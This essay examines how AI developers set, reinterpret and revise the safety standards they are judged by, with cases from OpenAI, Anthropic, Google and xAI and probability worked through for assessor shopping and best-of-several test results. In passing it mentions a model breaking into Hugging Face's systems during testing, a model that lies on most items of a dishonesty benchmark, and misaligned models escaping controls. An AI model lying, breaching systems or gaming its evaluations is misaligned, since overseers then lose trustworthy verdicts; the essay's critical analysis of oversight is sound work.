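# Letting AI developers or agents choose the standard they are evaluated against

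## What it means to choose the standard you are judged by

Companies that build the most capable AI systems largely write the safety standards they use to judge those systems. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released a coding model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a danger level defined in its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework attached extra safeguards to that level. But in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant some of those safeguards only for models that can also act for long periods without human direction.

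An evaluation should give outsiders new information. A customer or regulator who reads that a model passed will conclude that it is probably safe enough. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on the standard, which is everything that determines the verdict: what is tested, how, under what conditions, against which pass mark, who does the testing, and who may change any of it. If the developer chose all of this, the model may have passed because it is safe or because the developer picked a standard it was going to pass anyway, and outsiders can't tell which from the verdict alone.

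### The parts of a standard

Every evaluation starts with a property someone wants to assess, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Nobody can observe that property directly, so evaluators use a test, a set of tasks that stands in for it. OpenAI uses three such tests for cyberattacks and acknowledges gaps in each. One is a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player exploits a planted flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI says these puzzles cover only pre-scripted routes of attack.

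The test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers give the model, can greatly affect its score. OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex on whether it could solve a capture-the-flag puzzle within twelve attempts, but on CVE-Bench it measured how often a single attempt succeeds. Scoring rules can matter as much. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens seems to know less than it does if testers count refusals as wrong answers, and one earlier OpenAI model declined or deflected 30% of the questions on a biology test. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which is the cautious choice.

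A score means little without a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with human experts on biology tests, but it doesn't always use the same expert score. Every model beat the median expert's 22.1% on a virology test, but none reached the median expert's 42% on questions about laboratory protocols. For a third test, the company used the 80th percentile of expert scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that other developers compare a new model with their own previous one or with competitors' models. They warn that such a baseline moves with each new model, so small increases in risk add up without anyone noticing.

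The standard also includes the pass mark, which is the score that divides a pass from a fail, and the decision rule, which turns scores into action. The decision rule includes a sufficiency criterion, which sets how much evidence of safety is enough to go ahead. This criterion is often a judgement rather than a number. Before the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard, and found six complete ones in the monitoring system they attacked. OpenAI decided that these six should not block the launch, given their nature and the model's other safeguards.

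The remaining parts are roles that people fill. The assessor runs the tests or rules on the results. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Whoever holds the right to revise can change any of the other parts, and so can in effect control them all.

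### One model, eight ways to pass

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help unskilled people break into computer networks. It has the model attack 50 simulated office networks, with hacking tools and ten tries at each. Novices working without AI got into 3 of the 50. The developer's rule is to release the model without extra safeguards only if the model gets into at most 5 more networks than the novices did. The model gets into 13, which is 10 more than the novices, so it fails.

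Now give the developer control of one part of the standard at a time.

| Part | What the developer changes | What it can truthfully publish |
|---|---|---|
| Property tested | Measures what the model does unasked, not what it can do | "We gave the model routine maintenance work on 50 networks. It broke into none." |
| Test | Swaps the office networks for 50 well-defended ones | "The model entered 4 networks and novices entered none." |
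| Test setup | Allows one try per network, not ten | "The model entered 7 networks, 4 more than novices." |
| Comparison baseline | Replaces the novices with its previous model, which entered 10 | "The new model entered only 3 more networks than its predecessor." |
| Pass mark | Raises the permitted margin from 5 to 12 | "The model stayed within our margin of 12." |
| Decision rule | Adds safeguards only if the model also fails a test of working unsupervised | "The model did not meet both conditions for extra safeguards." |
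| Assessor | Hires a firm that counts only complete takeovers, as all 3 of the novices' were | "An outside firm confirmed 7 break-ins, 4 more than novices." |
| Right to revise | After the test, moves network attacks to a list of risks it merely studies | "The model meets every requirement of our current framework." |

Every sentence in the right-hand column is true, and the model is the same throughout. The predecessor in the fourth row would itself have failed the original rule, by 7 networks to 5, which is how a moving baseline hides accumulating risk. Choosing the firm in the seventh row after sounding out several others is assessor shopping, which means approaching several assessors and using the most lenient.

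Some of these changes could be good ideas. Well-defended networks may well be the ones worth worrying about, and a model that can't work unsupervised may be less dangerous than one that can. But a reader who sees only the published sentence can't tell whether the developer had a good reason for the change or made it because it was convenient.

### Marking, writing and changing

Critics of company safety tests often say that the companies "mark their own homework." The phrase conflates three complaints that need different remedies.

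In one arrangement, the developer grades its own model against a standard someone else wrote. For instance, OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a public benchmark built by academic researchers, on its own model and reported a score of 90%. A company that grades its own work can make mistakes or judge itself too generously, but an outsider with access to the model can rerun the test and catch either problem. Even here, the developer usually controls more than the grading. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the rest, and it chose the version in which the model gets no description of the flaw it must find.

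A developer that writes the standard creates a different problem, because it may grade honestly against a test that is too easy. Running the test again will only produce the same pass. A compliance audit will not help either, because outsiders then check only whether the company followed its own rules, which it did. Finding the weakness requires an adequacy assessment, in which outsiders judge whether the rules are good enough.

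Changing the standard after seeing the results is worse than writing it in advance, because the developer no longer has to guess which choices will favour its model. Reinterpreting a rule can have the same effect as rewriting it, which is why the GPT-5.3-Codex case drew objections. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also quoted Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

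The text partly supports each side. In the framework's main table, the risk column mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as the condition under which a model skilled at hacking could escape the company's controls. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI must have in place, including safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. That column contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI settled the question by itself, in the same document that announced the result.

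The remedy for this is a pinned standard, one that somebody fixes before the results are known and that the evaluated party cannot change or reinterpret alone. Standards may still need to change, and developers do not always change theirs to make them easier to meet. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had concluded that an upcoming model might have reached its highest danger level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had by then paused work on the upcoming model and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing. Most of the old framework dated from 2023, and holding a company to outdated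 rules would not make anyone safer.

### How other industries divide the work

The law already has rules for who judges toys, medical devices and aircraft. These rules differ mainly in which parts of the standard the maker controls.

Self-declaration is the maker's own statement that its product meets the rules, made without needing outside approval before sale. Someone else normally writes those rules. The maker works out which ones apply, tests the product or pays a laboratory to test it, keeps the evidence on file and signs the declaration. An authority may later demand the file or order the product off the market.

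A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU country authorises to assess products. It is called "notified" because the country notifies the European Commission of its choice. For many riskier products, the maker needs a certificate from one of these bodies before it can sell the product. The maker chooses which body to approach and pays for the assessment.

In delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff make certification findings on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this with aircraft manufacturers. An engineer employed by the manufacturer examines a design, finds that it complies with the federal rule and signs, and the signature counts as the regulator's own. This differs from self-declaration, in which a company vouches for itself without the state's authority.

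### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

AI developers have mostly used a different instrument, the safety framework, which is a document that sets out a developer's danger thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides the typical contents into four parts: how the developer's systems could lead to catastrophe, how the developer will gather evidence of dangerous abilities, what safety measures each level of ability calls for, and how the developer will make sure it follows the framework.

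Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to be harmed as a result. Older industries set limits on the likelihood of harm itself. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

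METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks include provisions for revising them, but only nine include capability thresholds.

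Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had joined the voluntary agreement, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it had chosen them. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it agreed that "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

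The companies were therefore to set their own limits. The commitments call for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but give none of them a veto. They also let each company change its approach later if it does so publicly and gives its reasons. A company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its framework.

There was a fair case for starting this way, because no outside standard existed for the companies to adopt. Even in March 2025, METR noted that there was no consensus on how much risk from these systems is acceptable, and no clear method for deciding. Developers also knew their systems best, since they knew how they had trained the models and had them months before anyone else. When OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its framework, it cited its "practical experience" of releasing models step by step and learning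 from each release.

Speed was another reason for voluntary policies. The original proposal, *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies* (ARC Evals was METR's earlier name), presented them as a testbed and as something companies could adopt quickly, with formal standards, third-party audits and regulation as possible later steps. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) added the political argument that, if the tests were accurate enough, people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule that stops work only when tests find a dangerous ability.

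Developers' knowledge is a much better reason to let them choose some parts of a standard than others. The people who trained a model are likely to know which prompts and tools bring out its abilities, and testers who ignore this knowledge will probably underestimate the model. But training a model doesn't teach anyone how much risk the public should bear, so a developer's expertise gives it no special claim to set the pass mark. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, so governments did not plan to leave the pass mark to companies permanently.

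## Finding out who chose each part of an AI developer's safety standard

To find out who chose a standard, a reader needs the developer's safety framework, the safety report for the model in question (which companies usually call a system card or model card) and the record of changes to the framework. The answer is usually spread across all three, and it helps to work in this order:

1. Pick one verdict, such as "this model stays below our threshold for automating research". A framework contains many standards, and different people may have set them.
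2. Find the version of the framework in force when the developer reached that verdict, and the version before it.
3. Write down each part of the standard: the property tested, the test, the test setup, the comparison baseline, the pass mark, the decision rule, the assessor and the right to revise. Next to each, note who set it and when.
4. Mark every phrase that leaves something to the developer's judgement, such as "if we determine" or "significantly more capable", and note who in the company does the judging.
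5. Line up the dates of rule changes with the dates of test results and releases. A change made two weeks after an awkward result needs more explaining than one made a year earlier.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a good document to practise on because it lists who holds each power and ends with a changelog going back to 2023. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would develop very quickly.

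| Part | What the policy contains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Property tested | Whether automation has dramatically sped up AI progress | Anthropic, which reworded the definition in April and July 2026 |
| Test | No fixed test | Anthropic's staff, who choose the evidence |
| Test setup | No fixed prompts, tools or computing budget | Anthropic's staff |
| Comparison baseline | The pace of progress without much help from AI | Anthropic, from its own data and estimates |
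| Pass mark | Double that pace | Anthropic |
| Decision rule | Crossing the threshold triggers plans for security, monitoring and testing, but a delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic |
| Assessor | Staff draft a risk report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| Right to revise | The same two people propose changes | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

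The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who approves releases, interprets the policy in unclear cases and proposes changes to it. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, but they cannot veto changes to the policy.

A small change in the baseline can reverse the verdict. Anthropic defines double the pace as two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind its models by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it ever saw without such help.

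Suppose Anthropic's models once gained 10 points a year on some scale, would now gain 6 without AI's help, and in fact gain 14. AI has more than doubled the current pace, but Anthropic has not crossed its threshold, because 14 is less than twice 10. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, explaining that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement and that a steady overall pace might continue. That argument is reasonable, but if the threshold had used only the baseline of 6, Anthropic would have crossed it.

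Other companies' frameworks contain similar choices. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes disputes at OpenAI, Google and xAI (the developer of the Grok models) in which the company that wrote the rule also decided how it applied. The table adds Anthropic's threshold for comparison.

| Framework | Rule | Who wrote it | How the company applied it |
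|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | The threshold is met if automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic | Not met in August 2026, met in November |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025, under revision since August 2026) | "High" ability in cybersecurity requires safeguards against a misaligned model | OpenAI | Required only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
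| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (as of February 2026) | A "material increase in performance" requires new evaluations | Google | Evaluations of an older model covered the update |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No release if the model lies more than 50% of the time on a set test | xAI | The limit did not cover a coding model |

### Getting around a rule without changing it

xAI's limit was unusually clear. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures dishonesty. One week after publishing this rule, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that models which act by themselves, as coding agents do, arguably pose a greater risk of escaping human control than chatbots do.

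A company could reasonably set different limits for a chatbot and a coding tool. If it writes down both limits before testing, readers know that it did not invent the exemption to accommodate a score of 71.9%.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also puts it just below the limit, which makes sense only if the figure counts lies. (Some benchmarks report good behaviour and others report bad behaviour, so it is worth checking which before comparing a score with a limit.) On that reading the model passed by one percentage point, under a rule that tolerates lying in almost half the test's cases. The pass is mostly information about where xAI drew the line.

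The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about wording in the company's framework that OpenAI called ambiguous. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the "High" level. Gallagher points out that it acknowledged only on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the same wording clear. Readers of a safety report can therefore search the later pages for words such as "ambiguous" and "intended", and check whether the condition the company relies on was already in the list of required safeguards.

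At Google, the question was whether old test results covered a new product. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run more safety tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

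ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure danger, and a mode that gives a model more time to think could raise its score without a new model. But Google's commitment depended on how much performance had increased, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. Google may well have run the extra tests. To rule out this problem, outsiders have to match the exact name and date of the model tested with those of the model released, and they couldn't do that from Google's answer.

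### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic acted more openly by changing the rule itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy arranges those safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, which deals mainly with people with limited resources who want chemical or biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

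Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the commitment. Williams and Freund listed the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the website of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic changed protection against model theft by state-backed hackers from a requirement at a future level to a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy, and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead.

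Anthropic also dropped a threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The company removed the threshold two weeks later.

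That looks bad, but Anthropic was still doing some of the work that the old threshold would have required, even as it removed the requirement. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the verdict.

The new version also added commitments. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally, and must explain in it why the benefits justify the risks. It also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do so. The ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

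Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite partly by saying that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

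Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it had planned for higher levels, citing the research institute RAND, which had described the strictest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic acknowledged that it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

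Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, gave a more uncomfortable reason, which was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" (quoted by Gallagher) to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, at great commercial cost, while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he thought staff would find it easier to be honest about risk if their conclusions had less severe consequences for the company.

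This evidence is valuable because it comes from someone who worked on the policy and had no interest in making the company look worse. It also confirms a basic problem with self-chosen standards, since the people who decide whether a model has crossed the line would also bear the consequences of deciding that it has. Karnofsky's solution was to make those consequences less severe. Anthropic could instead have given the decision to someone who would not bear them, although its competitors could still have overtaken it during a pause.

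Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to like it. They had never thought a pause likely, and the promise had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. They therefore preferred an open admission to a promise that nobody would keep, and they thought the risk reports and Roadmap were real improvements.

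They were less happy that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They noted that the company could have promised more on its own, for example by requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reporting.

Harsher critics saw the rewrite as confirming a prediction. Gallagher recalls that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for expensive training runs will not accept commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements bound only Anthropic, which is close to Anthropic's own explanation. Gallagher wants outside bodies to write the minimum standards,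 whereas Anthropic also says that third parties should ultimately judge developers' safety arguments but has lowered what it promises to do alone in the meantime.

The rewrite also had less legal significance than it might seem, because Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate because it wants the scaling policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and because legal requirements may differ. Readers therefore need to check which framework a company means when it says it complies with its own.

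Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as the new powers for the trustees. But in July, Anthropic narrowed the right to read unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

Older revisions contain smaller concessions. In October 2024, after finishing its latest round of testing three days late, Anthropic stopped specifying its danger tests in advance and lengthened the interval between full rounds from three months to six. It said that rushed testing had been producing worse results. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the level's security standard must protect against. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. It reasoned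 that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly didn't depend on theft. Both explanations are plausible, but someone who read only the current version would not know about the changes.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Competition also enters Anthropic's policy through marginal risk, which is the extra risk that a model adds to a world that already contains other developers' models. A company can accept that AI has become dangerous and still argue that its own model adds little to the danger.

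Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack this year is 2% without advanced AI. Three companies then release equally dangerous models. An attacker needs only one, so the chance rises to 8% once any of them is available. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, because the attacker would use another. Measured this way, each model has a marginal risk of zero, even though the three together have raised the chance of an attack by six percentage points.

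If the other two companies refuse to stop, the risk stays at 8% even if the third withdraws, and the third may lose the chance to do useful safety research. Marginal risk can therefore help decide whether one company should stop alone, but it can't show that 8% is acceptable to the people who would suffer the attack.

It also gives the developer a baseline that outsiders will struggle to check. The company has to estimate how dangerous its competitors' models are and how good their safeguards are, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to do so. The more dangerous a company assumes its competitors' models are, the safer its own model looks. If each company reasons like this with every new release, the baseline rises for all of them, much as it does when a developer compares a model with its predecessor.

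Anthropic has put some limits on its use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trustees must both approve the risk report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. If the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors. But Anthropic decides whether the argument has played a major part.

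Competitors also determine how much safety Anthropic promises. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started with demanding safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if others did not match them. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if its competitors have strong ones or if it has a clear lead. In either case, it promises to delay a model that could automate research until its protections are good enough. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless competitors, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

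### What outside reviewers found

A framework that a developer writes for itself is more informative when outsiders can judge it, and METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a report on time would have missed this problem.

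The next report, in August 2026, shows how much can depend on wording near a threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

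Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right, because the uncertainty in such an estimate is surely larger than 0.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

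Readers had little chance to form their own view. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's findings, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic also had the right to block publication of METR's October review of the risks from misaligned models. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

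The published part alone started a disagreement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, though on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the company's filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration. That rule is reasonable because by the time a trend shows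 up in finished models, the research behind it is over. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument that heavy penalties discourage candour. Once the threshold no longer threatened a pause, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, even though its current models had not clearly done so. But the declaration may have been easy to make because it required so little of the company. It commits Anthropic to security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports, and several of these were already goals in its Roadmap.

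Anthropic also assesses its own progress on that Roadmap. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded this goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after the company ran the comparison itself. A specific goal with a deadline is better than a vague promise to improve, and the result may be sound, but it would be more convincing if someone else had compared the two sets of jailbreaks.

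### When a company's own standard costs it something

Standards that developers choose for themselves do sometimes constrain them. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections while it was still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for them. To comply with its own standard, it developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic considered the burden reasonable. OpenAI probably gave up more in August 2026, when it paused work on a model that might have reached OpenAI's highest danger level for cybersecurity.

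Holding back a nearly finished model because of safety test results is stronger evidence that a company takes its standards seriously than a pass would be. A company benefits from passing its own tests whether or not the model is safe. Holding the model back costs it sales and gives its competitors time, so it is unlikely to do so unless the tests have found something it considers serious.

OpenAI had given itself the benefit of the doubt over GPT-5.3-Codex earlier the same year, so one decision against its own interests doesn't show that its other verdicts are sound. Still, readers can check a developer's record for such decisions. If a company has tested many models against its own standard and never delayed or restricted one against its own interests, its passes deserve less trust than those of a company that has.

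## Calculating how far the choice can change the verdict

How much to trust a pass depends partly on how many chances the developer had to get it and how much of the test they designed. We can estimate both effects with basic probability. The numbers in these examples are made up, but a reader who knows roughly how often a test goes wrong can replace them with real ones.

### Trying several assessors

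Call p the probability that an unsafe product passes a single assessor, and k the number of assessors the developer tries. The product fails one assessor with probability 1 − p. If the assessors err independently, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that it passes at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

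An assessor who wrongly passes one unsafe product in five has p = 0.2. With five such assessors, an unsafe product fails all of them 0.8^5 = 33% of the time and passes at least one 67% of the time. The chance of a pass is higher because the developer needs only one of the five to make a mistake, even though each assessor is as accurate as before.

To work out how likely a passing product is to be safe, an outsider also needs to know how many products are unsafe and how often safe ones pass. Suppose 300 of 1,000 products are unsafe, and a safe product passes a single assessor 90% of the time.

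| | One assessor | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products that pass | 60 of 300 | 202 of 300 |
| Safe products that pass | 630 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Share of passed products that are unsafe | 60 of 690, or 9% | 202 of 902, or 22% |

Trying again also lets 70 safe products pass that a single assessor would have wrongly failed, which is a good reason to allow second opinions. The harm comes from hiding the failures. If developers had to publish all five verdicts, customers would see that some products had passed once and failed four times, which they can't tell from the one certificate. An unsafe product gets that record 41% of the time and a safe one only 0.045% of the time, so 99.7% of the products with that record are unsafe.

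Real assessors are rarely independent. They may use the same tests or have the same training, and some dangers are hard for anyone to spot. If all five assessors always make the same mistakes, trying all five leaves an unsafe product's chance of passing at 20%. Suppose instead that they reach the same verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance of at least one pass is then halfway between 20% and 67%, or about 44%, and 16% of passed products are unsafe.

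Correlation between assessors' verdicts therefore limits both how much a developer can gain by shopping for a favorable one and how much an outsider can learn from honest repeat assessments. If five assessors all miss the same kind of problem, their five published passes provide little more evidence than one.

The formula also assumes that all the assessors are equally strict. If a developer knows of one that passes 60% of unsafe products, it can go straight to that assessor. Its chance of getting an unsafe product passed is then almost the same as if it tried five ordinary assessors, and it has no earlier rejections to disclose. A maker that picks its own notified body could do this, so requiring it to report every rejection would not be enough to prevent this.

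### Publishing the best of several tests

A developer can do something similar with one assessor, or with none, because a different sample of tasks or chance variation in the model's answers can move a test score by several points.

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores below 40% on a hacking test. The model's true score, meaning its average over a very large number of repeats, is 45%. Single results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points. If they follow a bell curve, 16% of them fall below 40%, which is one standard deviation below the true score. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the model has a 58% chance of passing (1 − 0.84^5). The lowest of the five scores averages about 39.2%.

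| True distance on the wrong side of the limit | Passes one test | Passes the best of 5 | Passes the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 31% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

Picking the best result therefore helps most when a model narrowly misses the limit, and helps little when it misses by a wide margin, unless the developer can run very many tests. An AI agent that can analyse the same data in dozens of ways may be able to run that many with almost no effort.

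Longer tests help. If most of the variation comes from the sample of tasks, using four times as many tasks halves the standard deviation. The model in the example would then be two standard deviations over the limit, and its chance of passing the best of five would fall from 58% to 11%. Another remedy, which needs fewer tasks, is to let the developer pick any result but base the verdict on one further run with new tasks. There is only one new result, so the developer can't select a favorable one, and the model's chance of passing returns to 16%.

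The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards, where developers want high scores. A developer that privately tests five equally good versions of a model and submits the one that scores highest can expect a score about 1.2 standard deviations above the model's true score. With twenty versions, the expected increase is about 1.9 standard deviations. A rival that tests and submits only one version gets no such increase, so it can rank lower even if its model is slightly better.

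Developers can also choose which benchmarks to show. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the charts OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 Astra model as "somewhat selected" to flatter the model, though readers could click through to the rest. This is one commentator's judgement. As with assessors, the remedy is to tell outsiders how many results the developer had to choose from, so they can estimate how much the best one overstates the model's performance.

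### Designing a test that persuades

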